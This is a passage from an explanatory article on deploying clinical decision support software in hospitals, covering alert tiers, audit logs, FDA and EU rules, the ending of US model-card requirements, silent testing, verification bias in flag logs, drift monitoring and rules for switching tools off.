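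Severity tiers like these reduce interruptions only if the software puts cases in the right tier. The tier should reflect how much harm a delay could do as well as how likely the disease is. A 10% chance of a brain bleed is more urgent than a 90% chance of mild anaemia. A randomised trial included Penda's green, yellow and red alerts, but it compared the whole system with care without an LLM, so it didn't test whether the tiers helped.

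Some systems ask clinicians to give a reason when they reject a suggestion. The reason could show whether the software was wrong, the clinician already knew about the disease or the patient had refused the test. Giving reasons for the 990 false flags in the example would add less than three hours if each took ten seconds. At 30 seconds each, it would add more than eight hours, and clinicians might just click the first reason on the list.

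If clinicians must give a reason for rejecting a suggestion, they may accept it to avoid the question, which would encourage automation bias. A hospital could ask for reasons only on high-risk flags, whether the clinician accepts or rejects them. Trial evidence is lacking on whether requiring reasons improves decisions.

High-risk flags also need a deadline and a named person who takes over if nobody answers. The deadline might be an hour for suspected sepsis and a week for a stool test that finds blood. The cancer trigger trial supports telephoning when email fails, but it didn't compare different deadlines. The trial's 328 calls would take about 27 hours at five minutes each. If a hospital escalated every unanswered flag, whatever the risk, much of the time spent on calls would go to false alarms, which could wear out the second person as well.

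### What to record

To learn from a missed diagnosis, a hospital needs to know what the software showed, which data and threshold it used, who opened the suggestion and when, and what they did about it. If possible, it should also record the diagnosis the clinician made before seeing the suggestion. Software can log nearly all of this automatically, so the main extra work for clinicians is writing down that first diagnosis.

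*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how detailed the software's part of the record can be. Its system, Decision2Care, works through an emergency case by answering set questions with probabilities instead of writing text. It logs each question, the patient data it used, the probability of every option and the rule that turned the probabilities into an action. One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen after gallbladder removal. From the history alone, the system gave an inflamed gallbladder a probability of 0.89, which was plainly wrong, and a blood clot in the lung 0.05. The clot's probability rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after one of the chest.

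A reviewer can also remove a result and run the case again to see whether it affected the diagnosis. When the researchers removed two blood tests for pancreatitis, accuracy in patients with that disease fell by 54 percentage points. Across 546 past admissions, the system was right 86.5% of the time and took a median of 2.2 seconds per case, so rerunning a case is quick. An LLM system using Claude Sonnet 5 was more accurate (91.7%) but took about 100 seconds per case. The study didn't test whether reviewers with such a log find more errors or prevent them from recurring.

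Someone also has to find out which diagnoses were right. Brodeur and colleagues checked patients' charts eight weeks after the visit and found that AMIE's list had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. The clinicians had received that list before the visit, so it may have influenced some of the final diagnoses. At ten minutes per chart, checking 100 patients would take about 17 hours.

A hospital can check a sample of flags instead, as long as it includes those that clinicians rejected or never opened. Finding the patients the software missed takes far more work. In the 10,000-patient example, only one in 595 unflagged patients has the disease, so a random search would take about 100 hours per missed case. It takes much less work to wait until a patient is diagnosed some other way and then check why the software hadn't flagged them, but this finds only the cases that are eventually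 diagnosed. There is also a lack of trial evidence that reporting such outcomes to clinicians improves their later decisions.

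## Legal requirements, local testing and monitoring

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a suggested diagnosis can determine whether the software is legally a medical device. Companies usually have to submit evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a device. In 2016, Congress excluded decision support software that meets four criteria from the legal definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consulting firm's transcript, gives the corrected text. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a developer that departs from it takes a risk.

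### Four criteria for exemption

Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria. First, it must not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns, which are repeated measurements such as an ECG trace. In the US, the ECG classifier from Taiwan and the chest X-ray program from Singapore would therefore be devices, however well they explained their results. Software may still use a person's written findings, such as "atrial fibrillation" in a clinician's ECG report, but it becomes a device if it works out the same diagnosis from five successive gaps between heartbeats.

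Second, the software must work with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results, published studies and guidelines. The FDA now accepts information that clinicians don't commonly discuss, as long as well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency doesn't address novel data sources, proprietary algorithms or emerging evidence. A model that found a previously unknown sign of disease in millions of records would probably fall into this gap.

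Third, the software must offer recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement. Software that advises patients or their carers doesn't meet this criterion. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific answer instead of several options didn't meet it either. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the agency's examples is a program that shows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. Such a program is still legally a device, so the agency could start enforcing the rules without a new law.

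Some evidence supports this change. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's mistakes more often when they saw five diagnoses than when they saw one, so a list is not obviously safer. However, the software itself determines whether the alternatives are improbable. If it wrongly rates the correct disease as improbable, the doctor will see a single confident answer when an alternative is most needed.

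Fourth, the clinician must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not have to rely primarily on the software.

### The kidney suggestion under the FDA's test

Suppose a program suggests chronic kidney disease for the 70-year-old woman with an eGFR of 52. An eGFR counts as medical information because it is a laboratory result. Several eGFRs taken months apart should also be acceptable, because the FDA lets software interpret a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry, although it treats heart enzyme readings over 24 hours as a pattern. The program should also list other explanations for a low eGFR, such as dehydration, unless her record makes them very unlikely.

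To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide four kinds of information:

- **Intended use.** The program might be for primary care doctors and for adults who are not on dialysis. The decision must not be urgent, and this one isn't.
- **Inputs.** The doctor should be able to see that the program uses eGFR results, urine tests and prescriptions, why each matters, and what quality of data it needs.
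- **Development and validation.** A plain account should explain whether the program follows a guideline or learned from patients' records. It should describe those patients well enough for the doctor to judge whether they resemble the clinic's own, and report the results of validation studies, including any groups in which performance was poor or untested.
- **Knowns and unknowns about this patient.** The display should show how her results match the definition of the disease. It should also say that nobody has tested her urine for protein, and flag any missing or unexpected values.

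The FDA wants the most useful of this information to come first, with further detail available on request, so that the doctor isn't overloaded.

One of the agency's examples of failure is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and clearly state its purpose and users. But they don't say exactly which information it takes from the record, whether they validated it on separate cases, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. A doctor can't review its advice independently, which makes the program a device.

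Small changes would also make the kidney program a device:

| Change to the program | Why it becomes a device |
|---|---|
| It also analyses a photograph of the retina | It uses a medical image |
| It raises an alarm for sudden kidney failure | The decision is urgent |
| It sends the suggestion to the patient | The user isn't a health professional |
| It hides how its developers validated it | The doctor can't review the basis |

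The fourth criterion would be harder for an LLM to meet. The reasons an LLM gives for a recommendation may not be what produced that recommendation, and a hospital often can't find out which patients' cases were in the LLM's training data. A doctor can usefully check its argument against the patient's record and the literature, but it's less clear that this counts as reviewing the basis for the recommendation, which the law requires.

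### Urgent decisions

The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Software that raises an alert for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. The 2022 guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion, and Covington reports that some critics objected because the criteria in the law don't mention urgency. The FDA has now moved the exclusion to the fourth criterion, which makes its reasoning clearer, but most software that raises urgent alerts is still a device.

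The agency's examples do not make clear when a use becomes time-critical. A program can be exempt if it estimates the risk of a future heart attack or stroke, but not if it estimates the risk in the next 24 hours. A program that recommends intravenous fluids from a hospital patient's daily blood tests can also be exempt, but one that predicts a hospital admission for heart failure from daily heart rates counts as time-critical.

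The exclusion is sensible because if nobody has time to catch an error, someone should examine the software beforehand. But FDA clearance doesn't give a doctor any more time to check a sepsis alert.

### Whether being able to check means that anyone does

The fourth criterion is about what the developer intends to make possible, so a program could meet it by providing a panel of excellent information, even if no doctor ever opens the panel.

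Opening the panel may not be enough either. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations that revealed a model's bias did not significantly protect clinicians from it, and participants in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The FDA argues in its guidance that automation bias gets worse when action is urgent. That is plausible, but the participants in these studies were reading written cases, not treating emergencies, so excluding urgent decisions would not eliminate the problem.

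The law's focus on information is reasonable, because doctors need it to check a suggestion and no regulator can make them think carefully. Still, the FDA could ask for better evidence that these checks work. It already notes that some developers may need to test usability. Those tests could also count how many right and wrong suggestions clinicians accept, which would be better evidence of independent review than a well-written label.

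### The end of model cards in certified records

Separate federal rules cover electronic health record software. Hospitals rely on certified record systems to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis score, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, a list often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, and how the developer will monitor it.

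This requirement is about to end. On 28 October, the federal office responsible for health records (ONC) published *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule that cuts back certification. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the auditors who work for Congress, confirms that the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026. In *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, Pennic (2026) explains that it also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools and keep their risk practices up to date. ONC expects savings of $1.55 billion from the whole rule, which removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven.

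ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. This is a strong objection, because a committee deciding whether to buy a tool needs a description of its training data, even if a doctor with ten minutes for a patient has little use for one.

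A developer that wants its tool exempted from FDA review must still let clinicians review the basis for the tool's recommendations, and the FDA's guidance asks for much of the information the cards contained. Nonalgorithmic therefore goes slightly too far when it argues that the rule against discrimination is now the only federal minimum requirement for tools outside FDA review. But the FDA doesn't review exempt products before sale, so a hospital may be the first to notice that the information is missing. The FDA's list also omits who paid for the tool and how its developer will monitor it. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 facts into their contracts and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept what the vendor offers.

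### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, which generally includes diagnostic software that needs an outside body's assessment under medical device law. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

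An American developer can avoid device regulation by making human review possible, while a European developer will have to make human oversight possible because its software is a regulated device. Neither legal system requires proof that reviewers catch errors in practice.

Article 14 doesn't yet apply to medical devices. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's summary and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* both give the 2028 date. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that developers need, which they failed to complete by August 2025. EU medical device law applies in the meantime.

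Even the 2028 duties may change. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* notes that machinery was exempted from direct regulation under the Act but medical devices were not, so device makers will probably have to follow both the Act and medical device law. But according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the Commission will be able to limit how the Act applies where a product's own law contains similar requirements.

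### Silent testing on local patients

Silent testing is the safest way for a hospital to learn how a tool will perform on its own patients, which neither a regulator's approval nor a good model card can show. The hospital runs the tool on live patients without showing clinicians the output. It stores each flag with the time and the data behind it, and later compares the flags with the patients' diagnoses.

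Testing on old records is quicker and is a useful first step, but it can make a tool look more accurate than it is. Old records contain entries that didn't exist when the doctor had to decide, such as diagnosis codes that staff add after discharge. In a silent test, the software has only the information entered so far. The hospital can also see whether the software flags the disease before clinicians suspect it, which the Epic Sepsis Model did poorly.

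Silent tests also reveal simple faults, such as mismatched units. Laboratories report creatinine, the blood measurement used to calculate eGFR, in different units. A normal result is about 1 milligram per decilitre, or 88 micromoles per litre. If the software expects the first unit but receives a result in the second, a healthy patient will appear to have severe kidney failure.

The test has to be large, especially if the hospital wants to compare groups of patients. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 patients have the disease and the software flags 85 of them. With 100 cases, the hospital can estimate the sensitivity of 85% to within about 7 percentage points. If 15% of the patients belong to an ethnic minority and the disease is equally common among them, the estimate for that group depends on about 15 cases and could be wrong by 18 points. To measure the group's sensitivity as precisely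 as the overall figure, the hospital would need about 67,000 patients. Most hospitals can't wait to see that many patients, but several that use the same software could combine their results.

A silent test doesn't confirm diagnoses by itself. The control group in the trial by Tsai and colleagues was in effect a silent test, but more than half of its high-risk patients did not have an echocardiogram, so nobody knows how many of the high-risk ratings were right. To get a reliable figure, a hospital has to offer the confirming test to at least a random sample of patients.

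Silent tests also raise an ethical problem. At Penda, the clinician couldn't see the silent LLM's red alerts about a young adult who later died. Before a silent test starts, the hospital should decide who reviews the most serious alerts, how quickly, and when that person should tell the clinician. Doing so may slightly affect the test's results, but that is acceptable if it saves a life.

### Small trials before a full launch

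A silent test can't show what clinicians will do with the software's suggestions, so the usual next step is to show the suggestions to a few clinicians in one department and closely observe how they respond. DECIDE-AI, an international guideline from 2022, lists 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones that researchers should report from these early studies.

Under several of the items, researchers should describe the software's users and their training, how much they used it, how often they agreed with it, and why they departed from its advice. Researchers should also report errors, harm to patients, how easy the software was to use, whether users improved with practice, and any changes to the software during the study. The four-week SHAKED study in an emergency department shows why they should report use, since a report on the quality of the advice alone would have missed that doctors were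 abandoning the software.

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline, so a study can follow it completely and still find that the tool is useless or dangerous. It doesn't set a pass mark for moving to a larger trial, so the hospital has to choose one beforehand, before anyone has become attached to the product. For the kidney program, the hospital might require that doctors answer at least 60% of flags and reject most of the wrong ones.

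Small studies also provide little evidence about rare harms. If none of 300 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The hospital should therefore introduce a tool that passes to a few more departments at a time, ideally in random order, so that it can compare departments with and without the tool.

### Why opened flags can make a tool look too good

Once a tool is in use, clinicians' answers seem to measure its accuracy without extra work. In the earlier example, 85 of the 1,075 flags are right. Suppose clinicians open 400 of the flags and confirm the disease in 60.

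| | Flags | Patients with the disease | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 400 | 60 | 15.0% |
| Not opened | 675 | 25 | 3.7% |
| All flags | 1,075 | 85 | 7.9% |

In the hospital's log, 15% of the tool's flags are correct, but the real figure is 8%. The log's figure is too high because clinicians tended to open the flags for patients who already worried them. This verification bias can lead to a bad decision. If a flag leads to a treatment that is worthwhile only above a 10% chance of disease, the log would make a flag seem enough to justify treatment when it is not.

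The log is even more misleading about missed cases. It has no entry for the 15 patients with the disease whom the software never flagged, and nobody has opened the flags for another 25 who have it. A hospital that counted only the 60 confirmed cases would conclude that the software had found every case.

The bias can also make the tool look worse than it is. If doctors skip flags about diseases they already know the patient has, many correct flags stay unopened.

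The remedy is to check a random sample of the flags that nobody opened. Suppose the hospital investigates 200 of the 675 and finds the disease in seven. The estimated positive predictive value is then

$$\frac{60+675\times\frac{7}{200}}{1{,}075}\approx 7.8\%$$

Allowing for chance, the true value is probably between 6.5% and 10%, which is precise enough to rule out 15%. At ten minutes per patient, the check takes about 33 hours. The sample must be random, because a doctor who picks 200 interesting cases will reintroduce the same bias. The reviewers should not know which patients the software flagged, if the hospital can arrange that. For a disease that only a scan can confirm, reading the records isn't enough, because the records of a patient who never had the scan won't show the disease.

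Only 15 of the 8,925 unflagged patients have the disease, so a random sample of 200 has a 71% chance of containing no cases. A sample with no cases would still be compatible with up to 1.5% of unflagged patients having the disease, or about 134 missed patients, which is more than the software finds.

A better plan is to check a larger share of the patients most likely to include missed cases, such as those whose scores were just below the threshold. If 900 such patients include ten of the 15 missed cases, checking a random half of them takes 75 hours and should find about five. Each case found then counts as two in the estimate. The hospital still needs a smaller random sample of everyone else, because otherwise it is assuming that the software misses nobody with a low score.

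### What to monitor after launch

A tool's performance can change over time because the patients, the data or the software have changed. This is called drift. For example, laboratories in the US have been switching to a new formula for eGFR that leaves out race. It gives many Black patients a lower result than the old formula and most other patients a slightly higher one. After the switch, a program that looks for values below 60 will flag different people, even if their kidney function is the same. A vendor may also replace the LLM behind a tool with a newer one, which can change all of the tool's suggestions at once.

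The number of flags is the quickest warning sign, because the hospital can count them without knowing which are right. If a tool normally raises about 90 a month, random variation will almost always leave the count between 62 and 118, so a month with 150 needs an explanation. A change in the share of flags that are correct takes much longer to detect. If that share is 8%, 90 flags contain about seven real cases. A fall to 5% would reduce that to four or five, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a single month.

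The review rate shows whether anyone sees the suggestions. A sudden rise in overrides after an update is also worth investigating. These figures are useful only if somebody records them and lets others see them. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review. If the reviewers let the AI's approvals stand, they reversed 58% of the cases it had not approved. The reviewers were not necessarily right each time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, obtained the records through a lawsuit, and otherwise nobody outside the programme would have known about the disagreement.

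Successful treatment can make the software seem less accurate in monitoring than it is. If an early alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient never develops full sepsis, the alert may look like a false alarm in the record. Reviewers therefore need to look at what the doctor found and did as well as the final diagnosis.

### When to switch a tool off

A hospital should write its stopping rules before launch, because it's easy to find excuses for a tool that everyone has spent a year installing. The limits in this table are invented, and the right ones depend on the disease:

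| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 62 or more than 118 flags in a month | Check the data feed and recent updates within a day |
| Clinicians answer under 80% of urgent flags on time | Change who receives them or how, and keep the model running |
| Checks of random samples show that fewer than 5% of flags are right | Return the tool to silent testing |
| The software misses a serious case that it should have flagged | Investigate, and pause the tool if the fault could affect others |
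| A wrong suggestion seriously harms a patient | Pause the tool that day |

The 5% limit would suit a tool whose flags lead to a test worth doing in patients with a 5% chance of disease. A hospital should apply the accuracy rules to important groups of patients as well as overall, although collecting enough cases from each group will take longer.

Switching off a tool can also delay diagnoses. If it finds 85 real cases a year and clinicians act on all of them, a two-week pause could delay about three. This is a good reason to investigate quickly, but not to leave a faulty tool running. During the pause, the software can keep running without showing clinicians its results, so that the hospital can check whether the repair has worked. Clinicians also need to know about the pause, because some may have stopped looking for the disease themselves.

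One named person should have the authority to turn the tool off without asking the vendor. A new version should go through silent testing again, preferably alongside the old one on the same patients, so that the hospital can see which suggestions have changed.

### What hospital guidance leaves voluntary

The main American guidance on this local work is non-binding. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership body, published it jointly in September 2025. 24x7's *Joint Commission, CHAI Release Initial Guidance* reports that it calls for policies on local validation, monitoring and use. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, report that it also covers governance, privacy, data security, the reporting of safety events, and assessment of risk and bias.

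In June 2026, CHAI followed this with detailed playbooks on subjects such as oversight committees, risk assessment and supervising vendors. The Joint Commission launched a certification for hospitals that can demonstrate sound governance, safeguards and monitoring. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) describes it as voluntary. CHAI's nearly 3,000 members include technology companies and start-ups as well as health systems and patients' groups, so some of the organisations behind the guidance also sell the products that hospitals are supposed to monitor. These vendors' technical knowledge is useful, but they have less reason than a hospital to want strict rules on when to stop using a product.

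The certification applies to the organisation. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, it doesn't evaluate individual AI products or judge which uses are appropriate. An accreditor could hardly test every tool on every hospital's patients. A doctor therefore can't learn from the certification whether a sepsis alert is right 8% of the time or 50%. The doctor would have to ask the hospital for that figure, and whether it was calculated from all the alerts or only from those that somebody opened.
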